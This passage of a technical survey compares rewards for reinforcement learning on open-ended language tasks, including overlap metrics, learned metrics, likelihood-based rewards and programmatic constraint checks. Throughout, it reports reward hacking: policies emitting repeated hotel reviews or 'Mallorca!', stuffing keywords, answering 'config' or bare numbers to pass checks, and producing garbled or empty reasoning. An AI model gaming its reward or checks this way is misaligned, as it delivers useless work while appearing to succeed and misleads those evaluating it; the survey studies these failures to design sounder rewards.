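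A later comparison casts doubt on whether overlap rewards work as well as reward models. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that a Llama model trained with a reward model scored about 13 points higher on open-ended tests than the Llama model that Chang and colleagues released. The two models come from separate projects, so the reward may not be the only cause of the gap.

### Rewarding key words in order

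BLEU gives "on" and "Tuesday" the same weight. Jiang and colleagues designed reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR) to count only the words that matter. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, prepares the reward before training:

1. It reads the prompt and lists the key points that an answer must address.
2. For each key point, it picks keywords of one or two words from the reference answer. On average, they make up about 15% of the reference.
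3. It writes three to six short Python functions that check the reference's style, such as its length, number of paragraphs and use of headings. Each function has a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

During training, a program searches the rollout for the keywords of each key point and lists them in the order in which they occur, including repetitions. It does the same for the reference and compares the two lists using the longest common subsequence (LCS), as ROUGE-L does for whole texts. With M key points, and with R and Y as the reference's and the rollout's keyword lists for one point:

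content score = (1/M) × Σ [LCS(R, Y) ÷ length of the longer list]

The style score is the total weight of the Python checks that the rollout passes. The reward is the average of the two scores. When there are several references (Jiang and colleagues used three), the program uses the best match for each key point.

Suppose the water notice has two key points, when the water will be off (keywords "off," "Tuesday," "9" and "1") and how to prepare ("store" and "Monday"). Matching whole words gives these scores:

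| Answer | When | How to prepare | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: good paraphrase | 3/4 | 0/2 | 0.38 |
| B: broken text | 4/4 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| C: days swapped | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.63 |
| D: correct notice plus unrequested advice | 4/5 | 2/2 | 0.90 |

Answer C came first under ROUGE-1 but no longer does. Swapping the days puts "Tuesday" after "9" and "1" and puts "Monday" before "store," so each list loses a match. B still beats A because the text between the keywords doesn't affect the score. D loses a little only because "Turn off the tap" repeats "off," not because of its false claim about lead.

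A style check for the notice might be:

`def evaluate(answer): return 15 <= len(answer.split()) <= 25`

A, B and C pass this check, and D fails it. In a group of A, B and C, the style score is therefore the same for all three and does not affect which answer GRPO favors. The advantages are −1.34 for A, +1.07 for B and +0.27 for C.

Adding a second reference worded like A raises A's content score to 1.00 and leaves B's and C's unchanged, so A becomes the only one of the three with a positive advantage. Under ROUGE-1, the same addition would leave C tied with A. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, though, using three references instead of one raised the average only from 30.7 to 31.1. Their references all came from language models and may not have differed as much as A differs from the original notice.

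### Results for RLVRR

Jiang and colleagues trained on 10,000 open-ended prompts and averaged the results of five tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
| GRPO with a random reward | 12.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 31.6 |
| Supervised, 10,000 prompts | 36.3 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 37.3 |
| Supervised, 100,000 prompts | 38.5 |
| GRPO with RLVRR | 39.8 |

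With a rubric-based judge as the reward, the average score was 37.2. The averages here are not comparable with those of Chang and colleagues, because the tests differ and these averages combine MT-Bench scores, which run from 1 to 10, with percentages from the other tests.

Jiang and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter model with different parts of the method removed. The full method scored 31.1, compared with 23.8 when BLEU was the reward. Without the style checks, the score was 28.3, so counting keywords in order was enough to beat BLEU. Without the content score, it fell to 18.1. The choice of keywords mattered less than one might expect. Picking 15% of the words at random as keywords, after excluding common words such as "the," still gave 27.0.

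Both rewards take little compute, but they shorten training only modestly. Chang and colleagues found that a fast BLEU program scored an answer up to 48 times faster than the 8-billion-parameter reward model. In Jiang and colleagues' runs, however, a whole training step with a reward model took only about 8% longer than one with BLEU or RLVRR, presumably because generating rollouts and updating the policy take most of the time.

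### Does BLEU beat supervised training?

BLEU beat supervised training by 4.6 points in Chang and colleagues' main comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model and lost by 4.7 points in Jiang and colleagues'. The choice of tests cannot explain this reversal. Both groups used the original Arena-Hard, with the same judge and the same comparison model. On that test, BLEU scored 29.3 against 22.1 for supervised training in the first study, and 44.1 against 53.2 in the second. The training setups differ in several ways:

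| | Chang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,000 with the lowest initial BLEU | 10,000 chosen at random |
| References | Written by people and various models | Written by GPT-4o-mini |
| Supervised training | 1 pass, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 passes, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| BLEU training | 1 pass, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 1 pass, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The amount of supervised training probably accounts for much of the disagreement. One pass through Chang and colleagues' data took about 156 supervised steps, while the BLEU run took 1,250. In an appendix, they also gave supervised training 1,250 steps:

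| Model | Supervised, 1 pass | Supervised, 1,250 steps | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 45.8 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.2 | 37.7 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.2 |

After the same number of steps, supervised training outperforms training with a BLEU reward on both Qwen models, as it does in Jiang and colleagues' results. Chang and colleagues rightly note that no comparison of the two methods is strictly fair. For instance, each BLEU step also requires the policy to generate 32 answers.

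Prompt selection may explain some of the rest. In Chang and colleagues' test, choosing prompts with low initial BLEU scored 4.6 points higher than choosing random ones, and Jiang and colleagues didn't select prompts this way. References written by a single capable model may also suit supervised training because they offer one consistent style to imitate, though neither study isolates this effect.

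References can also be worse than what the policy already writes. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models that already followed instructions, using references that included Reddit answers, web documents and the output of an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 rated the 3-billion-parameter model's answers 3.59 out of 5 before training. The rating fell to 3.37 after training with ROUGE-L as the reward and to 2.59 after supervised training.

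BLEU also lowered the average score of the Llama model that already followed instructions, from 40.9 to 39.4 in Jiang and colleagues' tests. RLVRR raised the same model's average to 46.3. The evidence so far suggests that BLEU is useful for teaching a pretrained model to answer requests, but that a model that already does this well needs a more selective reward.

### Evidence on reward hacking

Chang and colleagues used their human evaluation to check for reward hacking and found no sign that training with BLEU had produced bad text. The BLEU model's answers averaged 686 tokens with a repetition rate of 15.5%, compared with 947 tokens and 20.1% for one-pass supervised training. The stray fragments seen in 2017 did not reappear, and a likely reason is that pretrained models rarely write them and GRPO can only reinforce text that the policy samples.

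After training on BLEU, the 7-billion-parameter model began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the 3-billion-parameter model began 51.6% that way. The word appears in fewer than 1% of the references, so it should earn little BLEU, and models trained with the reward model developed a similar tendency to open with "Sure!" Chang and colleagues therefore attribute these openers to GRPO amplifying a tendency from pretraining. They removed the openers before the human evaluation to keep annotators from recognizing the models, so the ratings don't reflect them.

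These checks support the conclusion that one pass over 5,000 prompts did not lead to obvious gaming, but not the broader claim in the paper's introduction that optimizing BLEU is "far from overfitting to superficial n-gram matches." Gao and colleagues found that true quality can rise for some time before it falls. Chang and colleagues did not track quality against BLEU over a longer run, and they list training time among the things they did not fully explore.

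In a more direct test, Jiang and colleagues replaced the LCS formula with the share of keywords that appear anywhere in the rollout. The policy then wrote excessively long answers, and its average score fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the score with no content reward. Under this rule, extra text can raise the reward but never lower it. The LCS formula divides by the length of the longer keyword list, so repeating keywords lowers the reward.

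The same exploit appeared in two other projects. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that names the emotions in a video learned to list many emotion words, because each one was another chance to match the answer key. The researchers added a penalty for long lists. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote critiques of answers and earned reward for covering the points in human critiques. It produced far too many critiques. When the researchers switched to an F-score and trained for longer, it began repeating identical critiques.

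Jiang and colleagues offer answer length as further evidence that RLVRR resists hacking. Under RLVRR, answers grew longer early in training, then shortened and leveled off, while answers trained with a reward model kept getting longer. But RLVRR's style checks can reward a length close to the reference's, so the stable length may partly result from the reward itself. It is also weak evidence against exploits that leave length unchanged. Jiang and colleagues did not test broken text that contains the keywords in order, or false statements placed between them, and the scores of B and D show that the content formula allows both. Their better test scores, mostly from a judge that never supplied the reward, do show that such exploits had not become dominant by the end of a single training pass.

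Speech and translation research shows a milder problem, in which gains are largest on the rewarded metric. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared BLEU, METEOR and several forms of ROUGE as rewards for answering spoken questions. Each reward gave the best result on its own metric, usually with weaker results on others, though the BLEU reward had the best overall average. In *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rewarding BLEU did not produce the largest gain on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality.

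Some recent translation systems therefore combine overlap with a learned score. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) gives equal weight to a learned metric and ChrF++, which counts shared character sequences as well as words. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) adds 0.05 times the BLEU score to the output of a reward model. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 there, so even this small weight can add up to 5 points to a learned score that typically lies between −3 and 3.

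## Scoring by learned similarity or by the likelihood of a reference

Overlap metrics penalize Answer A, the good paraphrase of the water notice, for writing "dry" where the reference has "off." Learned metrics are meant to avoid this by comparing texts with a neural network trained to detect similar meaning. A newer group of rewards instead credits the policy's reasoning for making the reference answer easier to predict. Both approaches still need a reference answer for every prompt.

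### How learned metrics compute a score

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, divide the main learned metrics for translation into three kinds:

- BERTScore matches tokens. A pretrained language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the surrounding words. For each reference token, the program finds the answer token with the most similar embedding, and the average of these similarities is the recall. Precision comes from the same procedure in the other direction, and the two combine into an F-score. The result resembles ROUGE-1 with partial credit for synonyms.
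- BARTScore uses the probabilities of a text generator. It measures how likely the generator is to produce the reference after receiving the answer, or the answer after receiving the reference, or a combination of both.
- BLEURT and COMET predict a human rating. Their developers trained them on translations that people had scored. BLEURT takes the translation and the reference as input, and COMET also takes the source sentence.

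All three should handle A better than word counts do. Answer C, which swaps the two days, may still score well. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that COMET is insensitive to numbers and names, and a swapped day is a similar error.

### Hotel reviews and "Mallorca!"

Yan and colleagues tested what happens when these metrics supply the reward. They first gave small translation models ordinary supervised training. In a second phase, a model produced 12 candidate translations of each sentence, and the update shifted probability toward candidates with higher metric scores. They repeated this for each metric in six language directions. For English to German, the scores changed as follows by the time the rewarded metric peaked:

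| Metric used as the reward | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

COMET can fall below zero, which is why it can drop by more than 100%.

The model trained on BLEURT had stopped translating. It produced the same German text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a nearly identical one for another 386. The text praises a hotel's location and staff and contains a garbled word for "helpful." It scores 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." When trained on BARTScore for German to English, the model often wrote "Mallorca!" over and over, and BARTScore rose by 39% while BLEU fell by 99.7%.

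The damage from BLEURT depended on the language direction. In the three directions into English, training on it raised COMET and lowered BLEU by at most 7%. Testing BLEURT only on German to English would have given little warning of its effect on English to German. Training on BARTScore lowered the other metrics in all six directions, though only slightly for Finnish to English.

Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the English–German training data, so the translation model already produced such sentences easily. BLEURT's training data also comes partly from translation datasets, which they suspect made it score the same sentences too generously. For BARTScore, they blame the scoring method, because metrics based on generation probabilities tend to give high scores to text that is easy to generate, such as repetition. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not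 test them, for example by removing the hotel reviews and retraining.

They addressed this by adding information about individual words. Mixing in the supervised loss, as Paulus and colleagues had done with ROUGE, kept BLEU and BERTScore stable while the metrics trained on human ratings improved. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore, which compares texts token by token, also worked. To check for repeated outputs, the researchers measured the entropy of the 3,003 test translations, which is log₂ 3,003, or 11.55, if all of them are different. The entropy was 6.58 for the model trained on BLEURT alone, equivalent to only about 96 equally common outputs, and 11.55 for the model trained on the combined reward.

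BLEURT combined with COMET also reached 11.55, although neither metric scores individual words, so the benefit may come partly from combining metrics with different faults. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing metrics cannot reveal a fault they all share, and they did not collect human ratings of the translations. Their models were also far smaller than current policies, which are less likely to answer an unrelated request with a hotel review.

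### PrefBERT

Li and colleagues built PrefBERT, which, like BLEURT, predicts a rating, but for long answers to open-ended requests. The 150-million-parameter model takes the reference and the answer as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1. They trained it on about 19,000 examples with quality ratings from 1 to 5, rescaling each rating s to (s − 1)/4 and minimizing the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

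An earlier draft of the paper, *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization* by Liang, Li and colleagues, illustrates the case against older metrics with two responses to the same prompt. The prompt is a call to sign a petition to save *The Exorcist*, a canceled television series, with an instruction to respond in 66 words. One response supported the petition in 58 words, while the other used 688 words and objected that nobody can literally save a work of fiction.

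| Score | 688-word response | 58-word response |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Reward model, 3 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| PrefBERT | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that ROUGE-L and BERTScore do not distinguish the good response from the bad one. Under GRPO, however, the order of the scores matters more than the size of the gap, because the method rescales rewards within each group. If these two responses formed a group, every row of the table would produce advantages of +1 and −1. ROUGE-L would reinforce the better response, while BERTScore and the reward model would reinforce the worse one. Small gaps are still a problem because a little noise can reverse the order. PrefBERT also has a limitation that the example doesn't show: it doesn't receive the prompt, so it can detect a violated word limit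 only when the reference respects that limit.

The ROUGE-L run that lowered a Qwen model's rating was one of several in which Li and colleagues compared rewards on two Qwen models. GPT-4's ratings, out of 5, were:

| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
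| Reward model, 3 billion parameters | 3.79 | 3.99 |

BERTScore made both models worse and hurt the smaller one more than ROUGE-L did, so partial credit for synonyms was evidently not enough. PrefBERT raised the 3-billion-parameter model above an untrained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 3.69. PrefBERT also came close to a reward model 20 times its size. Li and colleagues think the reward model's result is inflated, because their human evaluation found that its policies wrote long, wordy answers, and language-model judges tend to favor length. Human raters also preferred the policies trained on PrefBERT to those trained on ROUGE-L or BERTScore.

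These runs made a single pass through about 29,500 prompts, and nobody searched for a text that PrefBERT rates highly against every reference. BLEURT, which has the same basic design, peaked for English to German only after 5,750 training steps. PrefBERT's results are good evidence that it is a better reward than ROUGE-L over a short run, but they are little evidence of how well it would work under longer optimization.

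### Evaluation metrics and reward models

Researchers call PrefBERT a reward model and BLEURT an evaluation metric, but both score the quality of a text. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward model researchers and evaluation metric researchers work on the same problem with little contact. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total.

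Gehrmann gives two examples of problems caused by this separation. A benchmark for reward models includes pairs of translations in which the better one is hard to identify, but its developers had not tried any translation metric on it. CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, chose correctly in 86% of the English-to-Chinese pairs, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did much worse on the Chinese-to-English pairs, choosing correctly in 59%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. In the second example, a metric trained to judge whether an article supports its summary had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, compared with 0.50 for the best general-purpose language model. A designer with a narrow task should therefore check whether a suitable metric already exists before training a new reward model.

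The older field has also documented failures that reward designers could learn from. According to Gehrmann, moving from measuring shared words to measuring similar meanings greatly reduced reward hacking. BLEURT and BARTScore are exceptions. Gehrmann also warns against merging the fields completely, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the English–German run, for example, a developer who used BLEURT both to train and to evaluate would have recorded a 15% improvement.

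### Rewarding a plan that predicts the next chapter

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) uses a reference without scoring the final text. The task is to write the next chapter of a novel, given a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the earlier chapters, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the chapter to be written. The policy reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the starting model then writes the chapter from the plan.

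During training, the frozen model doesn't need to write anything. It only computes how probable the book's real next chapter is, with and without the plan. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

Here p is the probability of each token given everything before it. Lower perplexity means that the text is easier to predict. The method, called verifiable rewards via completion likelihood improvement (VR-CLI), measures the percentage reduction:

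improvement = (1 − perplexity with plan ÷ perplexity without plan) × 100

Suppose a chapter had only four tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2 without a plan. Its perplexity would be 4.47. If a plan raised the third probability to 0.2, the perplexity would fall to 3.76, an improvement of 15.9%. Real chapters are much longer, and a plan makes little difference to most of their words, so real improvements are far smaller. Gurung and Lapata set the reward accordingly:

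| Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

A plan that doubles the probability of about 3% of a chapter's tokens earns the full reward. Before training, plans from the 7-billion-parameter model made the real chapters 0.06% harder to predict on average.

The researchers trained on 1,004 chapters from 22 books and tested on four other books. People who worked in creative writing compared pairs of generated chapters. They preferred chapters based on the trained model's plans to chapters written without a plan 76.5% of the time, to chapters from a model with supervised training 90% of the time, and to chapters based on the untrained model's plans 64.7% of the time. The last comparison isolates the effect of the reward, but each comparison had only 20 pairs, too few to rule out an even split between the trained and untrained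 models. The effect was weaker in a 3-billion-parameter model. In early tests, annotators almost always preferred real chapters to generated ones.

### Ranking rollouts by the likelihood of the reference

*NOVER* (2025) applies the same idea to a wider range of tasks, including general questions, translation and short stories. The policy writes its reasoning and then its answer, and the reward depends on how well the reasoning predicts the reference answer. A slowly updated copy of the policy computes the probabilities. The researchers found that percentage improvements varied too widely between prompts for stable training, so they ranked the rollouts of each prompt instead. With n valid rollouts, where rank 1 has the lowest perplexity:

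reward = (n − rank + 1) ÷ n

Eight rollouts thus receive rewards of 1, 0.875, 0.75 and so on down to 0.125. For questions with one correct answer, only the best rollout gets a reward. Ranking removes the effect of prompt difficulty on the rewards, but it also discards how much better one rollout is than another. GRPO therefore makes an equally strong update whether the best reasoning is far better than the rest or all eight are almost equally useless.

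The researchers matched multiple-choice answers against a key and used a language-model judge for open-ended questions. They report accuracy on seven datasets, one of which consists of stories that teach social skills to autistic children:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.1% | 24.2% |
| Base model, prompted to reason | 34.6% | 33.5% |
| Supervised training on the same data | 38.9% | 37.9% |
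| NOVER | 47.3% | 50.8% |
| Developer's instruction-tuned version | 46.4% | 67.7% |

NOVER clearly beat supervised training on the same data, but the ordinary instruction-tuned model did much better on stories. On a separate test where some questions have no answer because they rest on a false premise, supervised training scored 29.7% and NOVER 23.4%. The base model rarely recognized such questions, so reinforcement learning had few good rollouts to reinforce.

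*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines a ranking reward with a reward for self-correction. A rollout's ranking reward is the share of other rollouts after which the reference is less probable. Unlike NOVER, OPERA computes this probability after both the reasoning and the final answer. The self-correction reward is tanh(c/2), where c is the number of reasoning steps that contain an expression such as "wait" or "but" and raise the reference's probability. It is 0.46 for one such step, 0.76 for two and 0.96 for four. The total reward weights the ranking at 0.3 and self-correction at 0.7.

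Most of OPERA's improvement came before reinforcement learning. Supervised training on 20,000 synthetic reasoning traces raised Llama-3.1-8B's average over six tests from 20.9 to 44.3, and reinforcement learning added 2.7 points. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 52.6 to 55.2 after supervised training and to 57.2 after reinforcement learning. About two-thirds of Qwen3-8B's gain from reinforcement learning came from a single test whose scores had a standard deviation of around 10 points. OPERA did better than a rubric-based reward on all four writing tests, but that rubric applied the same four general criteria to every writing prompt, so the result doesn't extend to rubrics written for individual prompts.

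RLPR, another method from 2025, averages the probabilities of the reference's tokens rather than their logarithms, which makes the reward less sensitive to a single surprising word. In the four-token example, lowering the third probability from 0.1 to 0.0001 would reduce the average only from 0.26 to 0.24, but would raise the perplexity from 4.5 to 25. This matters for open-ended text because not every word choice in a reference can be predicted, even from a good plan.

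### Which exploits likelihood rewards prevent

In VR-CLI and NOVER, the reward doesn't depend on the wording of the final text, so a policy gains nothing by ending its answer with stray fragments, repeating keywords or writing about hotels. But the reward doesn't penalize a poor final text either. VR-CLI limits this risk by keeping the model that writes the chapter fixed. In NOVER, GRPO applies one advantage to the whole rollout, so a poor answer that follows helpful reasoning also becomes more likely.

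OPERA takes the final answer into account, which brings back some problems of overlap metrics. Answer C would probably score well, because a model that has just received C can predict most of the reference by copying from it. Yan and colleagues observed a related exploit when they trained on the half of BARTScore that measures the probability of the reference given the translation. They found suffixes that could follow a correct translation without lowering its score.

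*NOVER* brings the final text under the reward in a different way. In one experiment, the policy wrote a story and then an assessment of it, and a set of writing criteria replaced the reference. Because the story took the place of the reasoning, stories that made the criteria easier to predict received higher rewards. Accuracy on the story dataset rose from 50.8% to 64.4%. In 100 examples, human annotators preferred these stories on every criterion.

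### Exploits in the reasoning

The clearest evidence of gaming also comes from NOVER. When training used only the ranking reward and a reward for correct formatting, some runs produced ever longer, garbled reasoning. In others, the reasoning shrank to almost nothing, such as a single keyword naming the question's academic field. NOVER attributes both failures to a growing mismatch between the policy and the model that computes the probabilities.

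The formula suggests another cause for the long reasoning. Before ranking, NOVER adjusts perplexity for the length of the reasoning:

adjusted perplexity = exp(average negative log-probability ÷ (1 + log of reasoning length))

The formula favors long reasoning, although the adjustment is meant to reduce length bias. If the average negative log-probability is 1.2, the adjusted perplexity is 1.44 after 10 tokens of reasoning and 1.16 after 1,000. The longer reasoning ranks higher even though it has not made the reference more probable.

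Regularly updating the model that computes the probabilities prevented most of the failures. The researchers also added an efficiency reward, equal to the share of other rollouts that are both longer and worse at predicting the reference, and gave no reward to rollouts with broken formatting. They report that training with all these measures was stable for more than 200,000 steps.

Other exploits are so far only theoretical. Jiang and colleagues argue that OPERA resists gaming because it counts successful corrections without measuring their size, and because the reward levels off. But the count doesn't subtract steps that make the reference less probable. A policy could repeatedly introduce a mistake and correct it after a "wait," earning credit each time without overall progress.

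The reference may also leak. The policy never receives it during training, but may have memorized the text beforehand. Its reasoning could then recite the text, making the reference easy to predict without any useful planning. Gurung and Lapata reduced this risk by using books published in or after 2024. They also split the data by book, so knowledge of the training books could not raise the test results. Their synopsis comes from the real next chapter, but it is in the prompt whether or not the plan is, so restating it should earn little reward.

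The preference for one continuation among many is harder to avoid because it is built into the reward. Reasoning that leads to "fill jugs the night before" may make the reference's "store some water on Monday" less probable, although both are good advice. The synopsis reduces this problem for novels by fixing the main events in advance. NOVER's results suggest that the method works best when the prompt leaves little freedom. Accuracy was higher on questions where the model had to "find" or "classify" something than on those where it had to "analyze."

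Two studies checked how well the likelihood of a single reference tracks quality. Gurung and Lapata found a rank correlation of 0.33 between perplexity improvement and human preferences in 60 comparisons. OPERA's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.58 with GPT-4o's scores on 50 writing prompts with eight rollouts each.

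## Rewarding constraints that a program can check

The rewards in the previous sections need a reference answer for every prompt. A user's instructions sometimes include constraints that a program can check without one, such as "stay under 100 words" or "include exactly five numbers." Training on these checks makes models much better at satisfying the constraints, but often makes the rest of the answer worse.

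### From an instruction to a reward

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, paired prompts with checks as follows:

1. People write a constraint template with blanks, such as "the word {word} should appear {N} times," and a Python function that checks it.
2. A program takes an ordinary request from an existing dataset, fills in the blanks of one or more templates and appends the resulting sentences to the request. A list of conflicting templates prevents contradictions.
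3. During training, the functions check each rollout, and the reward is the weighted sum of their results.

Other projects either average the check results or give full reward only if every check passes. Partial credit is useful for hard prompts because the model can still learn from differences within a group when no rollout meets every constraint.

Suppose the building manager wants the water notice to include exactly five numbers and stay under 100 words. The checks could be:

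`def five_numbers(answer): return len(re.findall(r"\d+", answer)) == 5`

`def under_100_words(answer): return len(answer.split()) < 100`

Answers A to D all have the wrong number of numbers. Two new answers have five:

- Answer E: "Water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 1 (4 hours) for pipe repairs. Please store some water on Monday for (1) drinking and (2) flushing."
- Answer F: "1 2 3 4 5"

| Answer | Numbers found | Under 100 words | Average of the checks |
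|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 | Yes | 0.5 |
| D: correct notice plus unrequested advice | 4 | Yes | 0.5 |
| E: good notice with five numbers | 5 | Yes | 1 |
| F: five numbers and nothing else | 5 | Yes | 1 |

F is useless but earns the full reward. In a GRPO group of A, B, C and F, its advantage is +1.73, the same as that of the only correct solution in a group of four answers to a mathematics problem. If the group also contains E, the real notice, E and F get equal advantages, so the reward doesn't train the policy to favor E over F.

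### Why an exact check can still be gamed

F does contain five numbers, so counting more carefully would not help. The check is exact, but it covers only a small part of the request. Most texts with five numbers are not notices about a water shut-off. More checks would cover more of the request, but only the parts that a program can measure. Pyatkin and colleagues kept only constraints that they could easily pair with a Python function, which excludes accuracy and usefulness.

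Useless answers can also pass the checks more easily when they are short. Suppose a constraint applies to every word, and each word independently has a 98% chance of meeting it. An answer of 114 words then passes about 10% of the time, and one of 18 words about 70% of the time. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) measured these median lengths in *LIFT*, before and after training Qwen2.5-7B on Pyatkin and colleagues' constraints for 390 steps. By the end, 38% of answers had fewer than 30 words and still earned at least 0.8 out of 1.

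Rewarding other constraints encourages long nonsense. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the task was to find the most profitable discount at a flower shop, in a response of at least 972 words with several highlighted sections and certain keywords. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold type and didn't solve the problem.

### Gains on unseen constraints

The standard test of constraint following, IFEval, uses only 25 templates. In 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on it, but Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that the models had overfitted to those templates. They built IFBench, a test that adds 58 new constraints to requests people had sent to a chatbot. It has 300 prompts, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. Leading models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

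For training, the researchers wrote 29 further constraints, separate from those in IFBench, and combined them with the IFEval templates. They ran GRPO on roughly 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, usually with 16 rollouts each. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with fewer, even though the test prompts have at most three. Filling the blanks in the constraints from a wider range of values than the test uses worked about as well as using the test's own range, and often better.

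A Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters improved from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. The largest gain was on constraints about individual words, such as using only words whose length is a prime number, where accuracy rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. The model had not trained on the IFBench constraints, so it had learned more than a fixed set of templates.

Some of what models learn this way is useful. *SciIF* (2026) reports that similar training mostly improved the model's control of length, letter case, punctuation and forbidden words. The model wrote fewer introductory remarks that broke a required format, and it less often violated one constraint while meeting another.

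### The fall in answer quality

The same Tulu 3 model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to compare general answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well responses answered the request with the constraint removed. The model's responses scored lower after the training than before.

Some of this decline is legitimate, because a few constraints conflict with the request by design. One in IFBench tells the model to output a given sentence and ignore everything else, so a model that obeys will rightly get a low quality rating. But results from Yoon and colleagues show that such conflicts cannot explain the whole decline. Their training on checks alone raised constraint satisfaction but lowered response quality. Even on prompts where the model had already passed the checks before training, quality fell by 1.26 points on their 10-point scale.

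One of these prompts asks for an explanation of a Python function, with no word repeated more than five times. The original model explained the function in a short paragraph that met the constraint, but the trained model answered only "config."

Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in three pairs of released OLMo 3 models, from before and after reinforcement learning that included constraint checks. In each pair, the later model satisfied more constraints but answered the requests less well. The training also covered other tasks, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the checks caused the decline.

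The damage can extend to prompts without constraints. In Wei, Su and colleagues' *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), models trained on constraints more often began mathematics answers with the result instead of working step by step. They also solved fewer competition problems when allowed up to 32 attempts. In further experiments, changing only the opening of the answer affected the chance of finding a solution.

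### Adding a reward model's score

Pyatkin and colleagues' repair adds a reward model's opinion of the answer. With V as the sum of the checks and S as the reward model's score, the final reward is:

- V + 1 if V is positive and S is above 7;
- V − 0.5 if V is positive and S is 7 or lower;
- V if no check passes.

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. Suppose each check on the water notice is worth 1 and the reward model scores only A and E above 7. E then receives 3, A receives 2, F receives 1.5 and B receives 0.5. The good paraphrase now earns more reward than the five bare numbers, even though the paraphrase violates one of the manager's constraints.

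This ordering helps explain the cost in constraint accuracy:

| Test | Before training | Checks only | Checks and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The mixed reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The two runs also differed in other settings, such as the number of rollouts per prompt, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

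*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a stricter combination for its reasoning models. An answer that fails any check gets 0, and one that passes them all gets 1 plus a number between 0 and 1 that rises with its reward-model score relative to the rest of the group. F would always beat A, but E would beat F if the reward model gave E, the better notice, a higher score. With this reward, an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 23.9 to 42.1 on IFBench but fell from 89.9 to 86.3 on Arena-Hard. The larger, 72-billion-parameter reward model and a stronger starting policy may also have helped.

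Reward models can cause the opposite problem. In the preceding stage of the same project, training on the reward model alone raised the 8-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score from 71.7 to 89.9 but lowered its IFEval score from 66.3 to 45.5.

A language model can also judge whether an answer does what the user asked. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) rewarded an answer only if it passed every program check and a judge model confirmed that it fulfilled the intent of the request. They measured gaming with separate prompts that invite shortcuts. One prompt asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, and a model can game it by returning the placeholder `<<title>>`. The intent check lowered the share of gamed answers from 14.53% to 7.60%. With program checks alone, the share peaked at 66%, and a KL penalty did not solve the problem.

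Program checks remain useful alongside a judge. In *VerIF* (2025), a model trained with both scored 84.5 on IFEval, compared with 76.2 without the program checks and 74.7 without the judge. On CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints, removing the program checks made little difference, but removing the judge lowered the score from 72 to 59.

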